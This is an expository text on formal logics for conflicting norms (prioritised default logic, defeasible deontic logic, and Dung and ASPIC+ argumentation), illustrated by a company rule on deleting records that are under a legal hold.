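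One can also write an exception into a default's justification. If r1 becomes c : d ∧ ¬h / d, a hold blocks it and only the extension with ¬d remains. The program no longer has to prove that there is no hold, but someone still has to edit r1 for each new exception. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) avoids this editing by building general exceptions into the rules of inference. When two norms place opposite requirements on the same act, the calculus applies *lex posterior*, so r1 would defeat r2 and the company would delete the held record.

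### Adding a ranking

Gerhard Brewka (1994) and Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder (1995) left the defaults unchanged and added a priority ordering. The ordering may leave some pairs unranked and may be based on specificity, date, rank or anything else. A default is active when its prerequisite holds, nothing derived so far contradicts its justification, and its conclusion has not yet been derived. At each step, an active default may apply only if no higher-ranked default is active.

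Suppose r2 ranks above r1. Both are active at the start, so r2 applies first and adds ¬d. This contradicts r1's justification, so r1 never applies, and the only remaining extension is the one in which the company keeps the record. The priority requires no change to r1, which still applies to a closed account without a hold because r2's prerequisite is not met.

In some papers, *r1 < r2* means that r2 is the stronger rule, and in others it means that r1 is. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) uses the first convention and acknowledges that this goes against tradition. A company that stores its ranking in a file should state which convention it uses.

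A more serious problem arises when the condition of a rule itself rests on a default. Suppose the database contains a closing date and a message from counsel, and two further defaults interpret them. Default s1 concludes that the account counts as closed, and s2 concludes that the record counts as on hold. r2 still ranks above r1, but nobody has ranked s1 or s2. Brewka's definition accepts every extension that one can reach by completing the ranking into a single list and always applying the highest active default. One such list is s1, r2, r1, s2, and it has the following effect:

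1. s1 applies, so the account is closed.
2. r2 cannot apply yet, because nothing has established the hold. r1 applies, so the company deletes the record.
3. s2 applies, so the record is on hold.
4. r2 now has its prerequisite, but its conclusion contradicts the deletion.

The company has deleted a held record although r2 outranks r1. Under Baader and Hollunder's definition, s1 and s2 apply together in the first step, and the only remaining extension is the one in which the company keeps the record. (The example follows the structure of one that Baader and Hollunder used to show that the two definitions differ.) But their definition would also admit the deletion if establishing the hold took one more step than establishing the closure. *Borhan* (2023), which describes an implemented reasoner for prioritised defaults, mentions the same difficulty, that weak conclusions drawn early can block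 stronger ones later. Here the company can solve it by ranking s2 above r1, so that the program determines whether a record counts as held before it determines what happens to it.

### Defaults as reasons

John Horty interpreted this machinery philosophically in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and in a 2012 book of the same title. In his view, when someone uses a default, its prerequisite is a reason for its conclusion. The closing of the account is a reason to delete the record, the hold is a reason to keep it, and the priority ordering ranks the two reasons by strength. Horty also covers considerations that remove a reason without supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, if the hold notice turns out to be forged, it is no longer a reason to keep the record, but the forgery is not a reason to delete it.

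The ranking can itself depend on reasons. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which uses Horty's framework for a learning agent, distinguishes fixed priority theories, where the defaults have the same order in every context, from variable priority theories, where further defaults establish the order. In a variable priority theory, a clause such as "the Legal Hold Procedure prevails while litigation is pending" would be a default with its own prerequisite and exceptions, so an auditor could also ask why r2 won.

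A ranking of individual rules does not determine the outcome when several weaker reasons support the same conclusion. If a privacy clause and a storage clause both support deletion, perhaps together they should outweigh a clause that beats each of them separately. *The Logic of Reasons* lists this question, known as the accrual of reasons, among those that existing theories do not address or address inadequately.

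Suppose that nobody has ranked r1 and r2, so both extensions stand. Horty offers two ways of deriving duties from them, which Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of the book, compares with credulous and sceptical reasoning:

- O p holds if at least one extension supports p. The conflict is then a dilemma, with both O d and O ¬d in force. No extension contains d ∧ ¬d, so the absurd duties that standard deontic logic would derive do not follow.
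- O p holds only if every extension supports p. The conflict is then unresolved, and the company has no duty either way.

The choice changes the result of an audit. If both duties are in force, the company breaches one whatever it does. If neither is in force, the company breaches nothing, and a manager who destroyed the evidence could defend himself by saying that nobody had ranked the clauses.

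Horty argues that both options are viable. Thomason finds the argument convincing for duties but has a reservation about agents that have to act, because an intention has to be specific and what several plans have in common may not be a coherent plan. The overnight program has this problem, since by morning the file will either exist or not. The company therefore needs a separate instruction for unranked conflicts, such as keeping the record and asking counsel.

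Thomason points out that refusing to use weak defaults out of caution may let through conclusions that those defaults would have blocked. For example, a designer who distrusts informal messages might remove s2, the default under which a message from counsel counts as a hold. Nothing then opposes r1, so the program deletes the record.

Breaches require a different encoding. Once somebody has deleted the held record, d is a fact, so r2 cannot apply because its conclusion contradicts d. Every extension contains all the facts, so the only extension contains d. Both of Horty's definitions then imply that the company ought to have deleted the record. The simplest remedy is to give duties their own atoms, so that r1 concludes "the company must delete" and r2 concludes "the company must keep", and to add to W that the two exclude each other. The duty to keep the record then still holds after the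 deletion, and a log can show the breach.

### The order puzzle

One might expect a ranking without ties to settle every conflict. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, show that it does not, using a well-known puzzle from deontic logic. It is winter, and a corporal has orders from three officers:

- The captain, who has the lowest rank, orders that the heating be on in winter.
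- The major, who outranks the captain, orders that the window be shut in winter.
- The colonel, who outranks both, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on.

Liao and colleagues apply three published procedures to these orders. **Greedy**, which corresponds to Brewka's prioritised default logic, applies at each step the highest-ranked order whose condition holds and which causes no contradiction. At the start, only the captain's and the major's conditions hold. Greedy applies the major's order first, so the window must be shut, and then the captain's, so the heating must be on. The colonel's condition now holds, but Greedy does not apply his order because it would contradict the shut window.

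**Reduction**, based on work by Brewka and Thomas Eiter, begins with a guess. If the guess is that the heating is on and the window is open, the conditions of all three orders are met. The procedure removes those conditions, leaving "heating on", "window shut" and "window open", and applies Greedy to these. Greedy now takes the colonel's order first, rejects the major's because it conflicts with the colonel's, and then adds the captain's. The result matches the guess, so the guess is accepted. A guess of "heating on, window shut" fails because it triggers the same three orders, which again produce an open window.

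**Optimisation**, which comes from Jörg Hansen's work on conditional imperatives, goes through the orders from the highest rank down and keeps each one that the corporal can obey together with those already kept. It keeps the colonel's order, which has no effect while the heating is off, and then the major's. Adding the captain's order would turn the heating on and trigger the colonel's order, which contradicts the major's. Optimisation therefore drops the captain's order, and the only conclusion is that the window must be shut.

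| Procedure | Heating | Window | Order that the corporal does not carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Shut | The colonel's |
| Reduction | On | Open | The major's |
| Optimisation | No duty to turn it on | Shut | The captain's |

Each procedure violates a different officer's order. Greedy seems hard to defend because it violates the highest-ranking officer's order, but it never applies an order before its condition is true. Optimisation seems to respect the ranking best, but a corporal who leaves the heating off disobeys the captain's direct order, which nobody countermanded and which contradicts neither of the other orders taken singly. The right outcome depends largely on how strong one takes the combination of the captain's and the colonel's orders to be. If it is only as strong as the captain's order, it loses to the major's, as in Greedy. If it is as strong as the colonel's,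 it overrides the major's, as in Reduction. Liao and colleagues do not claim that any of the three is the right logic.

Perhaps the colonel also meant that the heating should be off if the window is shut. The procedures work only with explicitly given norms, so they do not cover such readings.

Once r2 ranks higher, all three procedures resolve the conflict between r1 and r2 in the same way, because neither clause triggers the other. In larger policies, some clauses do trigger others, and the procedures can then give different results. Suppose the records office requires staff to archive the record of every closed account. The security department, which outranks it, requires these records to stay encrypted. The legal department, which outranks both, requires every archived record to be unencrypted so that lawyers can search it. Greedy gives an encrypted archive, Reduction gives an unencrypted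 one, and Optimisation gives encrypted records that nobody has a duty to archive. An auditor with the clauses and the complete ranking still could not say which of these the company should have done, so the company also has to specify the procedure.

Reduction can produce more than one extension, even when no two norms have the same rank. In another example from Liao and colleagues, condition a triggers a norm requiring b and a stronger one requiring ¬b. Two still stronger norms require c given b, and b given c. A guess that contains b and c triggers the two strongest norms and so confirms itself. A guess that contains only ¬b does not trigger them, and it also confirms itself. Both guesses are therefore extensions.

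### The cost of computing an answer

Rintanen shows that, for propositional rules of any form, deciding whether a conclusion holds in every preferred extension is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, under both Brewka's definition and Baader and Hollunder's. Roughly, this means that even a machine that could instantly solve any NP problem would probably have no efficient general method for this task. One source of the difficulty is that each unresolved conflict may double the number of extensions. Thirty independent conflicts in one case could produce 2³⁰ extensions, more than a billion.

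If the ranking has no ties or gaps, exactly one default can apply next at each step, so there is at most one extension, and a program can compute it in polynomial time if the formulas are simple enough. Rintanen examined 14 restricted classes of default theory, and with partial rankings nearly all of them remained co-NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for them. The exceptions were theories whose defaults have no prerequisites and conclude a single atom or its negation, with equally simple facts. For these, a program only has to check whether an opposite default exists and which of the two ranks higher. Hardly any company policy fits this description, because almost every clause has a condition.

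These are worst-case results. A rule base with several hundred clauses need not be slow in practice, because a question about one record usually involves few clauses and even fewer unresolved conflicts. Rintanen also mentions implementation techniques that had already solved problems once considered too difficult. Speed also depends on the procedure. Liao and colleagues describe Greedy as efficient, but expect a high overhead for Reduction and Optimisation on large sets of norms when a program computes them through argumentation.

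A company that wants to guarantee fast computation could rank every clause against every other, including pairs that nobody expects to conflict. Many of these rankings will be arbitrary, but they can still decide cases. The list s1, r2, r1, s2 was such a complete ranking. A program can quickly compute its only extension, in which the company deletes the held record.

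## Defeasible logic and how it derives an obligation

Default logic produces two extensions when conflicting rules are unranked, and comparing extensions soon takes a lot of computation. Defeasible logic does not build extensions. When two rules with opposite conclusions apply and neither outranks the other, each blocks the other and neither conclusion follows. Donald Nute introduced the logic in the 1980s. Unlike most logics of its kind, it was meant from the start to be easy to implement. David Billington gave its proof theory a more exact form in 1993. Most later work on norms starts from the version in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, which Antoniou, Billington and colleagues published in 2001.

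### Facts, rules and a ranking

A defeasible theory is a triple (F, R, >), where F is a set of facts, R a set of rules and > the superiority relation. A rule has a list of conditions and one conclusion, and each of these is an atom or the negation of an atom. The arrow shows what kind of rule it is:

- A strict rule, a → q, has no exceptions. If a is beyond dispute, so is q.
- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ q, supports q unless a sufficient counter-reason applies.
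- A defeater, a ⇝ q, can block the conclusion ¬q but cannot establish q.

The standard example of a defeater is that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. Its weight is a reason to doubt that it can fly, but not a strong enough reason to conclude that it can't.

In the records policy, c again stands for the closed account, h for the hold and d for the deletion. Let g stand for "counsel has given a written release". The first three clauses become:

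- r1: c ⇒ d
- r2: c, h ⇒ ¬d
- r3: c, h, g ⇒ d

The company adds the ranking r2 > r1 and r3 > r2. The atom h has to mean "someone has placed the record on hold", which stays true after the release. If h meant "the record is on hold today", a release would make h false, r2 would no longer apply, and r1 would require deletion even without r3. Both encodings are reasonable, but whoever maintains the database has to know which one the rules use.

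The superiority relation matters only between rules with opposite conclusions. Adding r3 > r1 would have no effect, because both rules conclude d. The company therefore needs to rank only pairs of rules that can conflict, and it can leave even those unranked if it accepts getting no answer.

### The proof condition

A conclusion in defeasible logic carries a tag that shows how firmly the theory supports it:

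| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +Δq | q follows from facts and strict rules alone |
| −Δq | one can prove that q does not follow in that way |
| +∂q | q follows defeasibly |
| −∂q | one can prove that q does not follow defeasibly |

A minus tag on q is a result with its own proof. It differs from ¬q, which is a claim about the world, and from not yet having found a proof of q.

There are two ways to obtain +∂q. The easy one is to have +Δq already. Otherwise, −Δ¬q must hold, which means that facts and strict rules do not settle the matter the other way, and the theory must pass two further tests. Some applicable rule must support q, and every rule for the opposite must be either inapplicable or beaten by an applicable rule for q. Write A(r) for the conditions of rule r, R(¬q) for all the rules that conclude ¬q, and R⁺(q) for the rules that conclude q, leaving out defeaters. The two tests are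 then:

1. ∃r ∈ R⁺(q) such that +∂a for all a ∈ A(r).
2. ∀s ∈ R(¬q), either −∂a for some a ∈ A(s), or ∃t ∈ R⁺(q) such that t > s and +∂b for all b ∈ A(t).

Conversely, proving −∂q requires −Δq and a proof that either one of the tests fails or ¬q follows strictly.

A strict rule has no special status in these tests. If one of its conditions holds only defeasibly, a stronger defeasible rule can override it, so marking a clause as strict does not guarantee that it will prevail.

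### The records policy, three times

For now, a derived d means "the company must delete the record" and a derived ¬d means "the company must not delete it". *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention, under which a duty holds exactly when the rules defeasibly prove its content.

**The account is closed.** The only fact is c, and no rule yields h, so h is not defeasibly provable (−∂h). Rule r2, the only rule for ¬d, therefore does not apply. Rule r1 applies and supports d, so d is defeasibly provable (+∂d) and there is a duty to delete.

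Suppose the account is closed and the record is on hold, so the facts are c and h. Rule r2 is now applicable and supports ¬d. Two rules oppose it. Rule r1 is applicable, but r2 beats it, and r3 is inapplicable because nobody has released the hold. The theory therefore yields +∂¬d. It also yields −∂d, since no applicable rule for d beats r2.

**Counsel has released the hold.** The facts are c, h and g. Rules r1 and r3 are both applicable and support d. The only opposing rule is r2, and r3 beats it, so the theory again yields +∂d. It also yields −∂¬d, because r2 does not beat r3.

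A printout of such a proof lists the facts, the rules that applied, the rules that did not apply and why, and the entries in the ranking that decided the outcome. An auditor can check each line against the two tests without knowing anything about the program that produced the proof.

Without a ranking between r1 and r2, the second case would yield −∂d and −∂¬d. No duty could be derived either way, and the overnight program would still need an instruction for that situation. Variants of the logic differ on how far such a deadlock affects later conclusions.

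In prioritised default logic, r1 could win merely because it applied before another rule had established the hold. This cannot happen in defeasible logic, where a proof of +∂d needs either −∂h or a rule that beats r2. Since the theory proves the hold, it cannot also prove −∂h, however many steps the proof of the hold takes.

### Team defeat

In the third case r3 could have won alone. Suppose, however, that a marketing guideline, r5: c ⇒ ¬d, tells staff to keep the records of former customers, and that the company has declared r1 > r5. Nobody thought to rank r3 against r5. After the release, two applicable rules oppose deletion, and no single rule beats both of them:

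- r3 beats r2 but has no ranking against r5.
- r1 beats r5 but loses to r2.

The second test requires only that each opposing rule be beaten by some applicable rule on the supporting side. Rules r1 and r3 together beat all the opposing rules, so the company must delete the record. This is called team defeat, which Antoniou and colleagues illustrate with the platypus. It has fur and is a monotreme, which are reasons to class it as a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. Each reason against is weaker than one of the reasons for, so the platypus is a mammal.

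r1 can help establish the conclusion even though r2 beats it, but only if another rule on the same side beats r2, since the test covers every opposing rule. If the company had required a single rule to beat all opponents, someone would have had to foresee the combination of a released hold and a marketing guideline, and rank r3 against r5 in advance. Team defeat does not add up the strengths of rules, so two rules that each lose to r2 still lose to it together.

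Suppose the legal department meant clause 2.5 only to lift the ban on deletion, and someone therefore encodes r3 as a defeater, c, h, g ⇝ d. Under the condition above, and ignoring the marketing guideline, only strict and defeasible rules can beat an opposing rule on behalf of the team. The defeater stops r2 from establishing ¬d, but it cannot beat r2 on behalf of r1, so the result is −∂d and −∂¬d. The company has no duty to delete the record and no duty to keep it. Di Florio and colleagues print a slightly different condition, in which the beating rule t may itself be a defeater. Under that condition, r1 wins and the company must delete the record. Antoniou and colleagues mention an earlier variant of this kind and call such use of defeaters counterintuitive. For the records policy, the variant seems at least as natural as their own condition, since most people would expect the ordinary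 duty to revive once counsel has lifted the hold. A company has to record which version it uses together with the rules.

### Circles in the rules

Antoniou and colleagues prove that, if the superiority relation has no cycles, a theory can yield both +∂q and +∂¬q only when both follow strictly. This condition matters when several people edit the ranking. If the legal department enters r2 > r1 and the records office enters r1 > r2, each rule beats the other, and the theory proves duties both to delete and not to delete a closed account with a hold. A program can check the ranking for cycles before accepting it.

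Cycles among the conditions of rules are harder to notice. Suppose that a hold on one of two linked accounts extends to the other, which gives h₁ ⇒ h₂ and h₂ ⇒ h₁, and that neither account is on hold. Proving −∂h₁ requires first proving −∂h₂, which in turn requires −∂h₁. The logic does not detect loops, so it proves neither. Then r2 is neither applicable nor provably inapplicable, and the theory yields neither +∂d nor −∂d for either account. The records of linked accounts would accumulate even though nobody had placed a hold on them. A variant called well-founded defeasible logic treats such loops as failures. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, expects this variant's running time to grow with the square of the theory's size.

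### Duties and permissions

The convention of reading a derived d as a duty to delete works only if d never occurs as a fact. Di Florio and colleagues therefore forbid facts about anything that a rule concludes. But an auditor needs such facts, because a breach occurs when someone deletes despite a duty not to. The convention also handles permissions poorly. In their example, a law bans credit activities without a licence, and they encode the licence as a rule from "credit licence" to "credit activity" that beats the ban. Under the convention, anyone who holds a licence and has not been banned would have a duty to engage in credit activities.

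Defeasible deontic logic adds operators for obligation and permission to the rules. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, distinguish rules that yield obligations from rules that yield permissions. With O and P as before, the policy becomes:

- r1: c ⇒ O d
- r2: c, h ⇒ O ¬d
- r3: c, h, g ⇒ O d

The three derivations proceed as before but now end in O d, O ¬d and O d. Because O ¬d does not imply ¬d, the theory still proves O ¬d if an employee deletes the held record and d becomes a fact. Together, d and O ¬d are a violation, not a contradiction. The fact d can then trigger r4, the duty to tell counsel, or activate the next obligation in a compensation chain.

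The difference between having a duty and fulfilling it also matters in the order puzzle from the discussion of default logic, in which the colonel wants the window open whenever the heating is on. The captain's order creates a duty to turn on the heating, but this duty does not imply that the heating is on. At first, only the captain's and the major's orders apply, so the window must be shut. Once the corporal has turned on the heating, the colonel's order also applies and overrides the major's, so the corporal must open the window. Without deontic operators, one would derive that the heating is already on and that the window must be opened at once.

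Permissions can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted if the theory does not prove a duty to the contrary, and strongly permitted if a rule in the policy permits it. Suppose the company adds r6: c, k ⇒ P ¬d, which allows it to keep the record when the customer has asked it to (k), and ranks r6 above r1. For such a customer, r6 blocks the duty to delete the record and yields a strong permission to keep it. If r6 were instead a rule for O ¬d, the company would have a duty to keep the record. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a road sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light, which should not oblige every driver who passes it to turn.

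Governatori and colleagues consider two ways to write a strong permission. One uses a defeater, which blocks the opposite duty, and the other uses a special permissive rule like r6. Two permissive rules never clash, even if one permits an act and the other permits its omission, but a permissive rule does clash with an obligation to the contrary. Both ways block the same duties. The difference they find is that only permissive rules can have ordered lists of permissions as conclusions. In their example from American copyright law, the owner of an infringed work may claim actual damages or, instead, statutory damages. Permissive rules also seem easier to audit, since the proof ends in a permission and includes the clause that grants it.

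A drawback of weak permission is that it can arise from an unresolved conflict. If nobody has ranked r1 and r2, the theory proves neither O d nor O ¬d for the held record, so deleting it and keeping it are both weakly permitted. A clause that lets technicians shred a disk whenever deletion is permitted would then apply, so such clauses should require strong permission.

A policy can also use this feature. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells under about a dozen rules of defeasible deontic logic. One rule forbids the centre cell. A green sign permits it, and the permission outranks the ban. A red sign requires the cube to be in the centre, but neither this rule nor the ban outranks the other. Under a red sign, the cube is therefore permitted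 to be in the centre and also permitted not to be, and a further rule obliges the arm to stop moving whenever both permissions hold. A records policy could similarly require staff to ask counsel whenever deletion and retention are both permitted. Under Governatori and colleagues' definition of weak permission, this rule would also apply to cases that no clause covers, such as the account that has been dormant for ten years. Counsel would receive gaps and conflicts together, which is probably better than receiving neither.

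### Linear time and its limits

Maher proves that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory in time linear in the number of symbols in the theory. Default logic has no comparable result, even for most of the simple kinds of rule.

The algorithm works by deleting conditions and rules. In the first case of the records policy, c is a fact, so the program deletes c from the conditions of all three rules. Nothing concludes h or g, so it records −∂h and −∂g and deletes r2 and r3. Rule r1 then has no conditions and no opposing rules, so d follows. The program deletes each occurrence of an atom at most once, and with a suitable data structure each deletion takes constant time. Unresolved conflicts do not multiply the work, because the program never explores what would follow if a conflict were resolved one way or the other. Thirty independent conflicts leave thirty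 questions unanswered but take very little computation. Team defeat adds no computation either.

The program first rewrites the theory to remove defeaters and the superiority relation. Removing the superiority relation introduces two new atoms for every rule, two new rules for every entry in the relation, and up to four rules in place of each original one. The rewritten theory leads to the same conclusions about the original atoms, and its size grows only by a constant factor, but Maher reports that this factor was large in practice. A trace of the rewritten rules would also contain atoms that no clause of the policy mentions, so a company that wants readable proofs has to translate them back into the policy's terms.

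The speed depends on a restricted language. A rule's conclusion cannot be a disjunction, so "store the record on the server or in the vault" has to be a single atom, with no built-in relation to the atoms for "server" and "vault". Only an atom and its negation conflict, so the duty to delete a record by midnight does not conflict with the duty to keep the server switched off until morning unless a rule connects them. Maher gives this narrow notion of conflict as one reason the logic is fast, and he expects more complex proof conditions where the set of conflicting statements is unbounded.

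The result also covers only propositional theories. Real policies apply to any record and any employee, so a program must replace each general rule with one copy for every case. With a million records, r1 becomes a million rules, which is still manageable, but a rule that covers every pairing of those records with a thousand employees becomes a billion. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) proves the corresponding result for a variant designed for large data sets, in which inference is linear for propositional theories but exponential for arbitrary ones. For the full first-order logic, Maher cites a result that the conclusions are recursively enumerable. This means a program can eventually confirm any conclusion that follows, but it isn't guaranteed to stop when a conclusion doesn't follow.

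Governatori and colleagues prove that their system, which adds obligations and permissions, also has linear complexity. Some questions about the conclusions are much harder to answer. An auditor may want to know whether the company's reason for deleting a record would have held whatever further facts came to light. Di Florio and colleagues show that checking this is co-NP-complete. The answer is easy to see in the small records policy, where the closed account alone is not a stable reason because a hold would defeat it.

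### Programs that run the rules

The early reasoners were Deimos, which answers single queries and can handle hundreds of thousands of rules, and Delores, which implements Maher's algorithm and computes every conclusion. Two later programs, SPINdle and Turnip, recur in work on norms. SPINdle accepts propositional theories with facts, all three kinds of rule and a superiority relation, as well as rules with modal operators such as obligation. Turnip accepts defeasible deontic logic, and researchers have used it in experiments on encoding legislation. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) explains that in this logic a constitutive rule has a plain conclusion, while a normative rule carries an operator for obligation, permission, prohibition or exemption, and its conclusion may be a chain of duties. Waldner and colleagues instead ran their robot's rules on an implementation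 in answer set programming, a general-purpose language for logical search problems.

### Computing the ranking from the rules

All these programs need someone to supply the ranking. Casini, Meyer and colleagues compute the ranking instead in *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic*, published in July 2026. Description logics are languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Here, "closed accounts' records ought to be deleted" is a statement about a class. The program checks whether anything in a class could satisfy all the obligations at once. If not, the class is exceptional, and its obligations move up a rank. Held records of closed accounts are exceptional because r1 and r2 impose incompatible obligations on them, and released ones are exceptional even among those. To answer a query about a class, the program uses only the lowest rank of rules that is consistent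 with that class. It obtains all three answers for the records policy without a list of which rule overrides which.

The computed ranking reflects only specificity, so a company cannot specify that a later or higher-ranking clause should win. The problem is worse when two departments issue opposite duties under the same condition. If one clause requires the records of closed accounts to be deleted and another forbids it, the procedure moves both to the highest rank, treats them as strict, and infers that no closed accounts exist. Defeasible logic would only leave the duty undecided.

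The system also reproduces the fallacy of the prohibited exception, which Parent found in older preference-based logics, and derives that the records of closed accounts ought not to be on hold. This does not follow in defeasible logic, because its rules can be applied only from conditions to conclusions.

Casini and colleagues gain expressive power in return. Their language can describe a record by its relations to other things, such as belonging to a customer who is party to a lawsuit. It can also combine expectations with norms to derive what a typical member of a class presumably ought to do. Deciding what follows is EXPTIME-complete, which is no harder than in the underlying description logic but far from linear. The system does not yet cover individuals, so it can derive what the company ought to do with held records in general, but not what it ought to do with one particular file, which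 is what the overnight program needs.

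## Argumentation frameworks

In a dispute about the held record, one side would probably argue that the company must delete it because the account is closed. The other would reply that the company must not, because the record is on hold, and the first would answer that counsel has released the hold. Formal argumentation works out which arguments survive in an exchange like this. Most of the field builds on the theory in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. The theory makes no assumptions about what an argument contains and uses only the attacks between arguments.

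### Arguments, attacks and extensions

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. One can draw it as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. For the records policy, let A be the argument for deletion based on r1, B the argument against deletion based on r2, and C the argument for deletion based on r3.

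Let S be any set of arguments. Dung's definitions build on one another:

- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and contains every argument that it defends.
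- S is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it. (The name has nothing to do with priorities between rules.)
- S is a stable extension if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.

Suppose nobody has ranked r1 and r2 and counsel has not released the hold. A and B then attack each other, so each defends itself, and {A} and {B} are both admissible, preferred and stable. The empty set defends neither argument, so it is complete and is the grounded extension. A credulous reasoner can pick either preferred extension, while a sceptical reasoner who uses the grounded extension draws no conclusion about the record.

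Every framework has one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable one. An example is the badly written instruction from the discussion of default logic, c : ¬h / h, which puts every unheld record on hold. As an argument, it assumes that there is no hold and concludes that there is one, so it attacks itself. A stable extension must contain or attack every argument. It cannot contain this one, and it cannot attack it if no other argument does, so there is no stable extension, just as there was no extension in default logic. A preferred extension omits the faulty argument and can still be used to answer questions about other records. Dung considers this closer to what people mean by a default, and he denies that a missing stable extension always points to a bug. In a company it often will, so the program could answer from the preferred extensions and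 still report that no stable one exists.

### Computing the grounded extension

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, a program can find it as follows:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers the program has all rejected.
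4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments stay undecided.

Now suppose that counsel has released the hold, that r2 outranks r1 and that r3 outranks r2. B attacks A, and C attacks B. A and C both favour deletion, so they do not attack each other. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts it. It then rejects B, which was A's only attacker, and accepts A. In terms of F:

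- F(∅) = {C}
- F({C}) = {A, C}
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}

The grounded extension is {A, C}, and the company must delete the record.

Before the release, B kept A from being accepted. C adds no support for A, but it defeats B, the argument against A. Logicians call this reinstatement. Dung introduces it with two officials from warring countries, each of whom blames the other's government for blocking talks by refusing to recognize his own. One then adds that the other's government is a terrorist one, which justifies his own side's refusal and reinstates his original accusation. In that example the two accusations attack each other. If A and B attacked each other in the records policy, the result would be the same because C would still defeat B, so the ranking between r1 and r2 is unnecessary once a release exists.

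Reinstatement also helps if clause 2.5 only lifts the ban on deletion. In defeasible logic, encoding the clause as a defeater left the company with no duty either way under the usual proof condition. In Dung's framework, the release only has to attack B. This reinstates A and restores the ordinary duty to delete under r1.

The graph in the released case contains no loops. Dung proves that a finite framework without loops has exactly one complete extension, which is grounded, preferred and stable, so the company does not have to choose among these semantics. With loops, the choice can matter. For example, the grounded extension can omit arguments that belong to every preferred extension.

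Dung also shows that two clauses of a logic program are enough to evaluate a framework:

- acc(X) ← ¬defeat(X)
- defeat(X) ← attacks(Y, X), acc(Y)

An argument is acceptable unless another acceptable argument attacks it. An outsider could check the part of a policy engine that applies this rule in minutes. Most of what people could dispute is in the other part, which generates the arguments and the attacks.

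### What the abstract level leaves out

Dung's theory does not explain how to construct the graph. If a clerk drawing it by hand forgets the arrow from C to B, the program keeps a record that the company should delete, and nothing in the graph reveals the omission. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial, lists what the theory leaves out, namely how to build an argument from reasons, how its structure determines what attacks it, and how preferences determine whether an attack succeeds. Arguments at the abstract level also have no conclusions, so one cannot check whether the conclusions of the accepted arguments are consistent.

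ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying argumentation systems, in which the user chooses the logical language, the rules and the ranking. It grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007, and Modgil and Prakken (2018) develop it in a general form in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*. Arguments are trees that start from premises and apply rules. As in defeasible logic, → marks strict rules and ⇒ marks defeasible ones. Premises are either axioms or ordinary premises, and only ordinary premises can be attacked.

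Let m stand for "counsel sent a message asking for a hold", and let s2 be the rule that such a message puts the record on hold. B then has three layers:

- B₁: m, an ordinary premise
- B₂: B₁ ⇒ h, by s2
- B₃: c, B₂ ⇒ ¬d, by r2

An opponent can attack it in three ways:

- **Undermining** targets an ordinary premise. The mail server's log shows that counsel never sent the message.
- **Rebutting** targets the conclusion of a defeasible rule. The argument from r1 for deletion rebuts B₃. An argument that the register lists no hold on this record rebuts B₂, and thereby also B₃.
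- **Undercutting** targets a defeasible step without disputing its premise or supporting the opposite conclusion. The sender had already left the legal department, so s2 does not apply to the message. The record may still be on hold for some other reason.

A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises hold, so an opponent cannot attack a strict step or its conclusion and has to dispute something earlier in the argument.

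ASPIC+ calls a successful attack a defeat. Undermining and rebutting attacks succeed unless the attacking argument is ranked weaker than the part it attacks, so they also succeed when the two are unranked. Undercutting attacks succeed whatever the ranking. If clause 2.5 is read as only lifting the ban, the release therefore undercuts r2 and r1 applies again, without any ranking.

### Last link and weakest link

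The company ranks rules, but ASPIC+ needs a ranking of whole arguments. The tutorial gives two principles for deriving a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in each argument, while the weakest-link principle compares all their defeasible rules and ordinary premises. In the tutorial, a set of rules is normally weaker than another if it contains a rule weaker than every rule in the other set.

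Suppose now that nobody disputes that counsel sent the message, so m is an axiom, but the company considers a chat message poor evidence of a hold. It ranks the three rules s2 < r1 < r2. The argument for keeping the record uses s2 and r2, and the argument for deleting it uses only r1.

| Principle | Rules compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last link | r2 against r1 | Keep the record |
| Weakest link | s2 and r2 against r1 | Delete the record, because s2 is weaker than r1 |

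The tutorial's example has the same form. Someone who snores in a university library is misbehaving, and the library may deny access to people who misbehave, but not to professors. If the rule about snoring is the weakest and the rule about misbehaviour the strongest, a snoring professor loses access under last link and keeps it under weakest link. Some researchers prefer last link here, because the conflict is between the two rules about access, and the rule about snoring only determines when one of them applies. The tutorial also has an example with generalisations about people instead of norms. Someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scots like whisky, but fitness lovers do not. Here weakest link seems better, since doubt about whether the person is Scottish should weaken the conclusion that they like whisky.

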